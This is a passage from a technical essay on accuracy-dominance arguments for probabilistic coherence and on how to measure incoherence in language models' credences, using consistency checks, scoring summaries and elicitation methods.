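Betting losses can explain what is wrong with incoherent credences, but the size of the loss depends on how we limit the bets. An explanation based on accuracy needs no bets. Whenever someone's credences are incoherent, some coherent set of credences is closer to the truth in every possible world. The person could work this out without learning anything about which world is actual.

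Uniform assent gives credence 1 to both P and not-P, so it is exactly right about one and completely wrong about the other. Its squared errors are 0 and 1, which total 1. Constant half gives both statements credence 0.5, so its squared errors are 0.25 each, which total 0.5. These totals are the same whether P is true or false, so constant half is more accurate in both cases and therefore accuracy-dominates uniform assent. But it is just as uninformative, so switching to it because of this argument would only replace one trivial answer with another.

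Total squared error is the Brier score multiplied by the number of statements.

### Moving to the nearest coherent credences

Constant half is the projection of uniform assent onto the coherent set, meaning the coherent point nearest to uniform assent in straight-line distance. Moving from uniform assent to constant half reduces the error by 0.5, which equals the squared distance between them. The table gives the projections of several trivial answers. Each answer has the same error in every possible world because it treats all the alternatives alike.

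| Answer | Total squared error | Nearest coherent answer | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform assent on P and not-P | 1 | Constant half | 0.5 |
| Uniform denial on P and not-P | 1 | Constant half | 0.5 |
| Uniform assent on three options | 2 | Even split | 0.67 |
| Uniform denial on three options | 1 | Even split | 0.67 |
| Constant half on three options | 0.75 | Even split | 0.67 |

The projection can also be too opinionated. On the four statements about the bridge, uniform assent projects to credences of 2/3 in P, 1/3 in not-P, 1 in Q and 2/3 in "P and Q". The credence in Q stays at 1 because adjusting only the other three achieves coherence with the smallest total change. The result is certainty, based on no evidence, that the bridge will come in under budget. The projection's total error is at least 0.67 lower than uniform assent's in every world, as the theory guarantees. But constant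 half is more accurate than the projection in three of the four worlds, and if P and Q are both false, the projection's error is 2.33, compared with 1 for constant half.

### Proof for squared error

Write c for the incoherent credences, q for their projection and w for the truth values in any possible world, each as a list of numbers. Let |x − y|² stand for the sum of squared differences between two lists. We want to show that

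|w − c|² ≥ |w − q|² + |q − c|² in every world w.

1. The world w belongs to the coherent set, and the set is convex, so it contains the whole straight line from q to w. Points on this line have the form q + t(w − q), with t between 0 and 1.

2. The squared distance from c to such a point is |q − c|² + 2t(q − c)·(w − q) + t²|w − q|², where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

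3. No coherent point is nearer to c than q, so the last two terms cannot add up to less than zero. When t is very small, the t² term is negligible beside the t term. So (q − c)·(w − q) cannot be negative.

4. Setting t = 1 takes us all the way to w. The middle term is at least zero, so dropping it leaves the inequality above.

The left-hand side is the error of c, and |w − q|² is the error of q. Moving from c to q therefore reduces the error by at least |q − c|² whatever the facts are.

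The second half of the theorem is that nothing dominates coherent credences. If c is coherent, it is a weighted average of the possible worlds. Under those weights, the average error of any rival f is exactly |f − c|² higher than that of c, so f has a higher error than c in at least one world. Without this half, dominance would be no reason to prefer coherence, since coherent credences might be dominated too. But the proof covers all coherent credences, including constant half on a pair and the single-world answer, so dominance can't count against either of them.

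### From squared error to other scoring rules

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the original dominance argument for the laws of probability. The argument assumes that accuracy is what makes credences good, and that it is irrational to hold credences when some alternative is more accurate in every possible world. A theorem then shows that such an alternative exists for all incoherent credences. De Finetti had worked with squared error, but Joyce listed conditions that a reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet instead of choosing a single measure. In 2009 he gave a new set of conditions that did not assume the measure was about accuracy.

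The argument needs some restriction on the error measure. Suppose we use the plain distance between credence and truth value instead of the squared distance. Uniform assent and constant half then both have a total error of 1 on P and not-P, so neither dominates the other. On three options, uniform denial has an error of 1 in every world and the even split has an error of 4/3, so an incoherent trivial answer dominates a coherent one.

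Strictly proper scoring rules exclude this measure. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves both halves of the theorem for every continuous, strictly proper rule, as long as the list of statements is finite and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each statement. Lindley had extended de Finetti's result in 1982, but in his version a transformation of the credences had to be coherent, rather than the credences themselves, which made the result hard to interpret.

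The general proof replaces squared distance with a divergence that depends on the scoring rule. Let s(1, c) be the penalty for credence c in a true statement and s(0, c) the penalty for credence c in a false one. The divergence is the extra penalty that someone with real credence q expects if they report c instead:

d(q, c) = q[s(1, c) − s(1, q)] + (1 − q)[s(0, c) − s(0, q)].

Because the rule is strictly proper, this divergence is zero when c equals q and positive otherwise. For squared error, it is (q − c)². Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence given to whatever turned out true, and the divergence is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence that underlies the logarithmic market profit.

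Predd and colleagues show that every such divergence comes from a convex curve. Define φ(x) = −x·s(1, x) − (1 − x)·s(0, x), which is minus the penalty that an honest person with credence x expects. Then d(q, c) is the height of this curve at q above the tangent line drawn at c. Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence, and it obeys the same inequality as squared distance. If D is the sum of the divergences over all the statements, and q is now the coherent point with the smallest D(q, c), then

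D(w, c) ≥ D(w, q) + D(q, c) in every world w.

For both squared error and the logarithmic score, D(w, c) is the total penalty in world w, so the conclusion follows as before.

Under the logarithmic score, every coherent answer is infinitely far from uniform assent on P and not-P, so no answer is nearest. The theorem still holds, because uniform assent has an infinite penalty in both worlds and any coherent answer that stops short of certainty has a finite one. The answers that dominate uniform assent include constant half, credences of 0.99 in P and 0.01 in not-P, and the reverse, so here the dominance argument doesn't even favor ignorance over an arbitrary strong opinion.

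### Degrees of incoherence and guaranteed gains

The theorem compares incoherent credences with fully coherent ones, but people and models usually don't achieve full coherence. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, ask whether becoming less incoherent improves accuracy. They measure incoherence by the smallest divergence to the coherent set, using a divergence that comes from the same scoring rule that measures accuracy. They show that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy.

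One such way is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences. For uniform assent on P and not-P, the first step might be to 0.9 and 0.9. This reduces the total squared error from 1 to 0.82 in both worlds, and the squared distance to coherence from 0.5 to 0.32. Moving further, to 0.7 and 0.7, reduces the error to 0.58. The guarantee relies on the penalty being convex in the credence, so that the error at any point along the line is no more than the average of the errors at its two ends, weighted by how close the point is to each end.

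Other repairs carry no such guarantee. Replacing uniform assent with credence 1 in P and 0 in not-P removes all the incoherence, but if P is false, it doubles the error from 1 to 2. This is also one of the smallest possible repairs by total change, the measure that matches a cap on each stake. De Bona and Staffel's later work on updating notes that no proper scoring rule has total change as its divergence. When the statements are exclusive and exhaustive options, at least one of the repairs with the smallest total change guarantees a gain in accuracy under a given proper rule. Constant half is such a repair here, but minimizing total change alone doesn't distinguish it from the others.

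More generally, when the divergence is finite, the smallest divergence to the coherent set equals the largest improvement in accuracy that any alternative can guarantee. The inequality above shows that q guarantees an improvement of at least D(q, c), and no rival f can guarantee more. Some probability distribution produces q, and because the rule is proper, q has the lowest expected penalty of any credences under that distribution. The expected improvement from switching to f is therefore at most the expected improvement from switching to q, which is D(q, c). Since a guaranteed improvement can't be larger than an expected one, f can't guarantee more than D(q, c).

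So the degree of incoherence is the amount of guaranteed accuracy that someone forgoes. This gives a meaning to every comparison, including comparisons between credences that don't lie on the same straight line. But we can conclude that less incoherent credences are better only if we also assume that it is better to forgo less. That assumption has some plausibility, since a person who turns down a guaranteed extra $100 seems to choose worse than a person who turns down a guaranteed extra $1. The first person may still end up richer, though, if their options were better to begin with. Similarly, a well-informed but slightly incoherent forecaster may still be more accurate than a model that answers 0.5 to everything.

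### Scoring rules as a measure of practical value

Konek's example of Joshua's coin showed that reducing betting losses can make credences worse guides to action. Konek proposes using strictly proper scoring rules to measure practical value too, so that the measure reflects ordinary decisions instead of bets designed to exploit someone.

Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if P is true is on sale at price t. Someone with credence x in P buys it if x is greater than t. They can go wrong in two ways:

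- If P is false and x is above t, they buy the ticket and lose t.
- If P is true and x is below t, they don't buy it and miss a gain of 1 − t.

If we add up these losses over all prices from 0 to 1, weighting every price equally, the total when P is false is the integral of t from 0 to x, which is x²/2. When P is true, it is the integral of 1 − t from x to 1, which is (1 − x)²/2. Each total is half the squared error, so squared error measures how far someone's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged over a range of decisions. If we instead weight each price by 1/(t(1 − t)), we get the logarithmic score, which gives much more weight to decisions at very low and very high prices.

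Konek proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that averaging over choices between two options always yields a strictly proper rule. The theorem of Predd and colleagues then applies, so for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that lead to better choices on average in every possible world. The restriction to two options matters because incoherent credences don't determine an expected value for more complicated choices, and so can't be used to decide between the options.

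Accuracy and betting loss can rank credences differently. For example, Joshua has credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails for a coin with a 20% chance of heads. These credences are incoherent, so an opponent can make a guaranteed profit by betting against him, but not against someone who assigns 0.5 to each outcome. Yet Joshua's credences have a lower expected total squared error, 0.32 compared with 0.50 for constant half. They also do at least as well as constant half in expectation in every choice between two options.

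This is a good reason to prefer proper scoring rules for evaluating credences when the chances or the truth are known. It doesn't help a tester who knows neither and can calculate only the divergence to the coherent set. By that measure, assigning one half to every proposition still scores better than Joshua's credences.

### Choosing among the dominating answers

Many answers may dominate the same incoherent credences. Predd and colleagues give an example with credences of 0.95 and 0.55 in two statements, where the first implies the second. The first could be that the bridge will open this year and come in under budget, and the second that it will open this year. The table compares these credences with two coherent alternatives.

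| Outcome | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens under budget | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Opens over budget | 1.105 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| Does not open | 1.205 | 1.17 | 1.125 |

Both alternatives have a lower total squared error than the original in every row. The nearest coherent credences are 0.75 and 0.75, which imply that the bridge has no chance of opening over budget. The other alternative gives that outcome a 30% chance. Neither dominates the other, and choosing between them requires knowledge about bridge projects.

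The nearest coherent credences can also depend on the scoring rule. Hess and Levine's formulas show this for someone with credence 0.99 in P and 0.5 in not-P. The second credence implies 0.5 in P, which conflicts with the first. Under squared error, the nearest coherent credence in P is the average of 0.99 and 0.5, or 0.745. Under the logarithmic score, it comes from averaging their log odds, which gives 0.909. If P is false, the logarithmic answer has a total squared error of 1.65, compared with 1.23 for the original credences. So an answer that guarantees an improvement under one rule may not do so under another.

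Philosophers call this the Bronfman objection. If several rules are legitimate and each favors different replacements, it is unclear that someone with incoherent credences has a reason to adopt any of those replacements. According to Pettigrew, Joyce replies that the objection wrongly assumes that people with incoherent credences should move to credences that dominate their own. Pettigrew agrees that this assumption is false but argues that the objection can be stated without it, by asking what it means to call a whole class of rules legitimate. It might mean, for example, that one rule is correct but we can't identify it, or that there is no fact about which rule is correct.

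In Konek's discussion of Joshua's coin, Joyce makes the same reply with an analogy. The weather in Vostok, Antarctica, is worse than the weather in Churchill, Manitoba, in every season, but that is no reason to recommend Churchill's climate. Joshua's credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, so their total squared error is 0.68 however the coin lands. Coherent credences dominate his only if they put heads between about 0.42 and 0.58. His evidence supports 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so he should adopt those credences even though they don't dominate his current ones. Their error would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads.

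Joyce's reply preserves the claim that incoherence is a fault but gives up any advice about how to correct it. A tester who wants only a score is less exposed to the objection and can choose the scoring rule in advance. The choice may still matter if the score is meant to reflect both accuracy and usefulness. Konek shows that, for credences of 0.9 in P and 0.2 in not-P, no small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both the logarithmic score and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. Squared error doesn't conflict with either of them in this way for a statement and its negation. Konek has not extended this result to longer lists of statements.

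### Learning new evidence

A ranking by degree of incoherence might also change for no good reason when people learn something new. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic 2021) describes two people, A and B, who each spread credence over the possible chances θ of a coin landing tails, from 0 to 1. Coherence requires the total to be 1, but A's credences follow the curve 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite total, and B's follow 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has a total of π. They toss the coin once and multiply their credence in each θ by the probability of the result given that θ.

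| Person | Total before the toss | Total after tails | Total after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| B | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

B is closer to coherence before the toss and after tails, but A becomes perfectly coherent after heads. Both followed the same procedure, so which ranks higher depends on luck. Babic concludes that comparing degrees of incoherence can mislead us about who is more rational, and that what matters is whether the updated credences can be rescaled to total 1.

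The example relies on leaving the updated credences unscaled. This has odd effects even for coherent people. Someone who starts with credence spread evenly over all values of θ would have credences totaling 0.5 after one toss. Babic answers that automatic rescaling would erase the incoherence that the graded approach is meant to measure. The infinite totals, at least, are not a concern when scoring a model, because any finite list of credences between 0 and 1 is a finite squared distance from coherence.

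But luck can also determine whether an agent becomes coherent when her credences are ordinary numbers. In an example from De Bona and Staffel's paper on updating, Jane has credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. If she learns B and follows the usual rule of dividing her credence in each conjunction by her credence in B, her new credence is about 0.44 in both A and not-A, which is incoherent. Suppose she also has credence 0.05 in each of "A and not-B" and "not-A and not-B". If she learns not-B instead, the same rule gives her 0.5 in both A and not-A, which is coherent.

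De Bona and Staffel avoid this by changing the rule so that people plan updates that don't add to their existing incoherence, which amounts to updating from a nearest coherent set of credences. In the original example, Jane's plan to have credence 0.5 in A after learning B adds nothing to her incoherence of 0.1, measured by total change. Clara, who starts with the same credences but plans to have credence 0.3 in A, adds 0.13. People who carry out plans that add no incoherence have coherent credences afterwards, whatever they learn. This answers the objection about luck, but it also means that we can no longer use their incoherence afterwards to tell them apart. A tester should therefore compare AI models on the same questions with the same information, and not read much into a change of ranking after one of them receives new evidence.

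### Avoidable error

For a statement and its negation, the inequality in the proof becomes an equality when we use squared error. The total error is the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences plus the error of those credences. The answerer could have removed the first part by reasoning alone, while the second depends on the facts. The table shows both parts in a world where P is true.

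| Credences in P and not-P | Avoidable error | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (uniform assent) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (constant half) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 (single-world answer, right) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 (single-world answer, wrong) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

On longer lists, the total error can be larger than the sum of the two parts but never smaller. A tester who knows only the credences and the logic can calculate the first column and report it as avoidable error. This is a sounder basis for a score than betting loss because it is in the same units as the Brier score and doesn't depend on a limit on stakes.

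The first column does not show whether one model is more accurate than another. It ranks constant half ahead of the model that answered 0.9 and 0.3, even though constant half's total error is five times as large. It also gives that model the same score as the one with the two credences reversed.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a less incoherent method of answering will be more accurate. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that beyond a certain point, changing how people reason to make their judgments more accurate in expectation often makes those judgments more incoherent. This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which shows only that more accurate credences exist, not that a person or a model with limited time could find them.

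## How the choice of questions decides which trivial answers pass

Avoidable error, like any measure of incoherence, depends on which statements the tester includes. A model that assigns one half to every statement has no avoidable error on P and not-P, but an avoidable error of 0.08 on three exclusive and exhaustive options.

### Ten consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether the answers to a few logically related questions obey one rule of probability. Paleka and colleagues use ten such checks to test forecasting models. Three involve conditional credences, such as the credence that the bridge will come in under budget given that it opens this year. A bet on a conditional credence counts only if the condition turns out true.

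In the rules below, each statement stands for the credence in it. The last three columns work out the rule for each constant answer.

| Check | Rule | Uniform assent | Uniform denial | Constant half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P + not-P = 1 | 2, fails | 0, fails | 1, passes |
| Paraphrase | P = P reworded | 1 = 1, passes | 0 = 0, passes | 0.5 = 0.5, passes |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | P ≤ Q | 1 ≤ 1, passes | 0 ≤ 0, passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes |
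| And-or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 2 = 2, passes | 0 = 0, passes | 1 = 1, passes |
| And | (P and Q) is at least P + Q − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of P and Q | 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1, passes | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, passes | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes |
| Or | (P or Q) is at least the larger of P and Q, and at most P + Q and at most 1 | 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1, passes | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1, passes |
| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | 1 against 2, fails | 0 = 0, passes | 0.5 against 1, fails |
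| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 1 = 1, passes | 0 = 0, passes | 0.25 against 0.5, fails |
| Chained conditional | P × (Q given P) × (R given P and Q) = (P and Q and R) | 1 = 1, passes | 0 = 0, passes | 0.125 against 0.5, fails |
| Expected evidence | P = (P given Q) × Q + (P given not-Q) × (1 − Q) | 1 = 1 + 0, passes | 0 = 0 + 0, passes | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25, passes |

Assigning probability 0 to every question fails only the negation check, and assigning 1 to every question fails only the negation and "but" checks. Assigning one half to every question passes the negation check but fails the "but" check and the two conditional checks, which are among the checks that track forecasting accuracy most closely.

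Answering one half to every question gives a trader a logarithmic profit of 0.17 on the "but" check, 0.07 on the conditional check and 0.19 on the chained one, all far above the 0.01 threshold for failure. On the "but" check, the trader moves the prices of P, "Q but not P" and "P or Q" from one half each to 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and earns log(32/27), or about 0.17, whatever happens. Where answering yes to every question or no to every question fails a check, the profit is infinite.

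The same arithmetic covers every other constant. Suppose a model gives credence x to everything.

- Negation requires 2x = 1, so x must be 1/2.
- "But" requires x = 2x, so x must be 0.
- The conditional check requires x² = x, and the chained one x³ = x, so x must be 0 or 1.
- The other six checks hold for any x. Expected evidence, for instance, requires x = x² + x(1 − x), which is always true.

So a tester who used only those six checks would give every constant answer a perfect score. The negation check combined with any one of the "but", conditional or chained conditional checks rules out all constant answers.

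Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the paraphrase, expected evidence and negation checks, but they expect that passing a variety of checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. This holds for forecasters who give the same answer to every question, but the even split and the single-world answer pass all ten checks. If the even split gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations of P and Q, its credences are 0.5 in P, 0.25 in "Q but not P" and 0.75 in "P or Q". The first two add up to the third, as the "but" rule requires.

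The even split can give the same proposition different credences in different checks. In the negation check, it gives P a credence of 1/2. In the consequence check, P implies Q, which leaves three possible combinations of truth values. P is true in only one of them, so it gets a credence of 1/3. The answers within each check are coherent, so a tester who scores the checks separately will not notice that the credence in P has changed.

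### Question sets that no constant answer can pass

A test can rule out constant answers by including questions with different numbers of options. If a model gives credence x to each of k exclusive and exhaustive options, its credences add up to kx, so they are coherent only when x is 1/k. That is 1/3 for a three-way question and 1/4 for a four-way question, so no constant is coherent on both.

If a model gives credence x to each of k options, its total differs from 1 by |kx − 1|. The smallest correction spreads this difference equally among the options, so the largest change to any credence is |x − 1/k|. The best constant answer across three-way and four-way questions is 7/24, halfway between 1/3 and 1/4. Its credences add up to 0.875 on a three-way question and 1.167 on a four-way one, and each credence must change by 1/24 in either case.

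An error of 1/24, or about 0.04, may be hard to distinguish from noise in a model's answers. The tester can make this error larger by choosing questions whose numbers of options differ more.

| Numbers of options | Best constant | Largest change on each question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7/24 | 0.04 |
| 2 and 3 | 5/12 | 0.08 |
| 2 and 4 | 3/8 | 0.125 |
| 2 and 10 | 3/10 | 0.2 |

No constant answer passes the whole three-label test used by Li and colleagues. A model that gives every statement the same credence must answer 1/3 for its credences in the three labels to sum to 1, but 1/2 for its credences in a statement and its negation to sum to 1.

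Mixing question types also exposed a fault in Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The sum of its credences in a statement and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But its credences in the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Most of both errors arose because Jev gave single labels an average credence of 0.380, while coherent credences in three such labels must average 1/3. The excess of 0.047 counts once in a negation pair but three times in the total for three labels. Asking for all three labels in one multiple-choice question would have hidden this excess, because Jev's credences in the options of such a question always add up to 1.

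The even split and the single-world answer still pass these mixed tests, because both are coherent for any number of options.

A model that splits its credence evenly among the options in each question can give the same option 1/2 in one question and 1/3 in another. A tester can catch this by scoring the two questions together, since making the answers coherent requires changing at least one of those credences by 1/12 or more. But a model could instead list the most specific alternatives, spread its credence equally over them and derive every answer from that distribution. A tester can't catch this with any set of questions, because all the answers come from a single probability distribution.

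### Combining scores from many questions

A test may contain thousands of checks, so the tester has to summarise them. The table compares four summaries of the logarithmic profit, weighting the ten checks equally. The last column uses Paleka and colleagues' results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from prediction platforms.

| Summary | Uniform assent | Uniform denial | Constant half | o1-mini |
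|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst average on any one check | Infinite | Infinite | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean | Infinite | Infinite | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 0.01 |
| Share failed | 20% | 10% | 30% | 46% |

Constant half has a better (lower) mean than o1-mini and fails fewer checks. Uniform denial fails the fewest of all, and all three constants have a perfect median. These results reflect the mix of checks more than the answers. Constant half incurs no penalty on seven of the ten checks, and removing those seven raises its mean from 0.04 to 0.14.

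The infinite means are a separate problem. Paleka and colleagues also use a measure that stays finite. They imagine a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the world many times and counting how often the event occurs. The score is the size of the violation divided by the typical error that such counting would produce. For negation, this is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

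where a and b are the credences in P and not-P. The 0.001 prevents division by zero. On this measure the mean over the ten checks is 0.17 for constant half, 0.25 for o1-mini, 3.2 for uniform denial and 6.3 for uniform assent. Constant half still beats o1-mini. The scores for the other two constants are finite but rather arbitrary, because they depend almost entirely on the choice of 0.001.

The median has a different weakness. If a model fails only one kind of question, and that kind makes up less than half of the test, the median can be zero however bad the failures are. Dragonevskiy encountered this in a study of four small open models, having planned in advance to abandon the project if the median incoherence was below 0.05 for every model. The medians, which pooled negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity checks, ranged from 0 to 0.024, so under the plan the project should have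 ended.

The results were different for negation alone. With yes-or-no questions in Russian, the median for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.47, close to the 0.5 that a model would score by always answering yes or always answering no. For Qwen2.5-3B it was 0.18, even though that model's pooled median was 0.000. Dragonevskiy concluded that pooling was at fault, because a model can pass the other three kinds of check by answering confidently without any knowledge. Failures can also be concentrated in certain subjects. On negation and paraphrase checks, Qwen2.5-7B had a median of 0.000 for questions about capital cities but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths.

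Pass rates don't measure the size of a failure, so they can rank two models in the opposite order from their average error. Li and colleagues compared Jev with the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote out when asked. The two probabilities in a negation pair should sum to 1. Jev's sum was off by more than 0.1 on 19.0% of pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B's on 11.9%. But the average error was 0.064 for Jev and 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B, because Qwen3.8-27B's failures were much larger.

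Adding easy questions cannot dilute the worst-case score, but a single garbled answer can determine it, and a longer test is more likely to contain one. The safest approach is to report each kind of check separately, alongside the score that constant answers would get on it. Baseline-adjusted scores also start from that constant-answer score.

### Why scores compare only on the same questions

Adding statements to a test can never lower the largest-change measure. If a set of credences is coherent for the longer list, it stays coherent when the new statements are removed. So any repair of the longer list also repairs the original one, and must change some credence by at least the original score. In betting terms, the opponent can ignore the new statements and place the same bets as before.

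*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* requires that adding statements never lower a measure of inconsistency, on the grounds that new information cannot resolve an existing contradiction. A score averaged over statements doesn't meet this requirement, since adding coherent statements lowers the average.

How much the score rises depends on how the new statements connect to the old ones. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's possible returns for two stocks into four ranges and asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 questions about each stock. No logical rule connects one stock's return to the other's, so the score for both sets of questions together is the larger of the two separate scores. They then added 16 joint statements, such as "stock A's return will fall in the lowest range and stock B's in the highest." This raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average, more than the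 model's entire score of 0.0021 in the basic test with one stock.

Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight statements to separate the effect of logical connections from that of test length. Each set had four statements about the range of stock A's return and four joint statements. In the "linked" sets, the joint statements covered every range for stock B while holding stock A's range fixed, so their credences had to add up to the credence in that range. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint statement used a different range for stock A, so this rule only required its credence to be no higher than the credence in that range. The linked sets scored 0.0010 higher on average, and a version with two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021. Two tests of the same length can therefore differ in how much incoherence they expose, and a lower score on one doesn't show that a model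 is more coherent.

### The cost of a complete test

The ten checks cover only some of the rules coherent credences must obey. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests a way to cover all of them for a chosen list of statements. The tester lists a set of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, then builds every statement by combining some of them. The linear program for the largest guaranteed profit then covers everything coherence implies for the model's answers, so if a model passes, no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent.

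The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and statements, so it is manageable if the tester keeps the number of outcomes small. The four ranges in the stock test give four outcomes for one day and 256 for four days. But each additional independent statement doubles the number of outcomes, so the program soon becomes too large to write out.

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary list of credences is coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) explains why this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to verify but every known method for finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

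- A solution is quick to verify because it can always be short. If credences in k statements are coherent, some distribution that gives weight to at most k + 1 worlds produces them.
- Finding a solution is hard because the problem includes ordinary logical satisfiability as a special case. If every credence is 1, the credences are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together.

The problem can be hard even for types of statement whose ordinary logical consistency is easy to check.

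Column generation can test credences for coherence without listing every possible world. It starts with a small set of truth assignments, some of which may be logically impossible, and finds weights that reproduce the credences while putting as little weight as possible on the impossible ones. A logic solver then searches for a possible world that would reduce this weight. If the weight reaches zero, the credences are coherent. If it is still positive and no such world exists, they are incoherent. This is often much faster than a full search, but it isn't guaranteed to be quick.

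### What small groups of statements miss

Most practical tests therefore check small groups of statements. Paleka and colleagues use groups of at most four. Twenty statements form 1,140 groups of three, compared with more than a million possible worlds if the statements are independent. Dragonevskiy describes a series of such tests, each allowing larger groups than the last, in which the score is the worst violation in any group. For a fixed maximum group size, the computation grows polynomially with the number of statements. The score never falls as the maximum size increases, and it equals the full largest-change measure when one group contains every statement.

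Finger gives an example of an inconsistency that can't be found by checking small groups of questions. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. If every patient has at least two of the genes, every patient has at least one gene from any pair. The percentages for any single pair are consistent with this, because 20% of patients could have both genes, 40% only the first and 40% only the second. But all three percentages together imply that patients have 1.8 of the genes on average, which is impossible if everyone has at least two.

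A bettor can exploit this only by using all three pairs together. Suppose the bettor trades tickets that each pay $1 if true, selling one on each of the three "at least one of this pair" statements for $1 and buying one on each gene for $0.60. This leaves the bettor with $3.00 − $1.80 = $1.20. If a patient has one or two of the genes, the bettor pays out $1 more on the tickets sold than the gene tickets bring in. If the patient has none or all three, the payouts are equal. The profit is at least $0.20 on six tickets, so the largest change needed for coherence is 0.2/6, or about 0.03.

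Checking only small groups of options can also let a trivial answer pass. Suppose exactly one of ten options is true. The credences in any pair must add up to no more than 1, so a constant credence of 1/2 passes every pair. Likewise, a constant 1/3 passes every group of three, although its ten credences add up to 3.33. To rule out all constants, the tester needs at least one check on the total for all ten options.

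Small groups are sometimes enough. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) sets out a theorem by the mathematician Vorob'ev about probability distributions for overlapping groups. If the distributions agree wherever the groups overlap, and the pattern of overlaps contains no loops, a single distribution fits them all. We can construct it by drawing an outcome for one group and then extending it to each neighbouring group, given the part they share. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) also gives the converse, that for any pattern with a loop, some distributions agree on every overlap but cannot all come from one distribution.

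The three pairs of genes form a loop because each overlaps the other two. If we remove the "at least one" statement for any one pair, the loop disappears and the remaining credences are coherent. A tester who arranges groups without loops can therefore get a complete test with little computation, but only by leaving out the connections needed to detect the doctor's mistake.

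## Reading credences out of a model

Every incoherence measure takes a list of credences as input. The tester has to extract these from the language model, and the extraction method can create or hide incoherence. The table lists five methods.

| Method | What the tester does | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Asks the model for a probability | A habit of claiming near-certainty |
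| Token probability | Reads the probability of "yes" as the first word of the answer | The text before the answer, and a pull towards one word |
| Sampling frequency | Asks the same question many times and counts the answers | A tendency to repeat the likeliest answer |
| Choice between bets | Offers bets at different odds | Caution about betting, or misread odds |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations | The training labels and the type of classifier |

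Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. The second method reads these probabilities directly.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but the numbers can be close to 1 whatever the question. Matta and colleagues had a Qwen model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and rate its confidence in each answer. At most one of the different answers to a question can be right, so the confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. The totals differed from 1 by 5.06 on average, because the model endorsed nearly every answer it had written. When Kim and Kang (2026) gave models answers to rate in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, the models were barely more confident in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones.

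A tester can read a credence from token probabilities by asking a yes-or-no question and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The division is necessary because the model may put most of its probability on other ways of starting a reply. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checked whether a low combined probability distorts the result by also sampling full answers and having another model grade them. The two methods had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 group averages, which is reassuring for averages but less so for single statements.

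A larger problem is that token probabilities depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, across five open models and four question sets. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Rescaling can't fix this, because the ranking of the answers changed too. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757. A tester who measures the probability of P after one prompt and of not-P after another could therefore find incoherence that comes entirely from the prompts.

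### Repeated samples

Counting a model's answers measures its credences only if the model gives each answer with a frequency equal to its credence in that answer. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness, and there is no general reason to expect it to hold. For example, a forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain who has to answer "rain" or "dry" will be right most often by always answering "rain".

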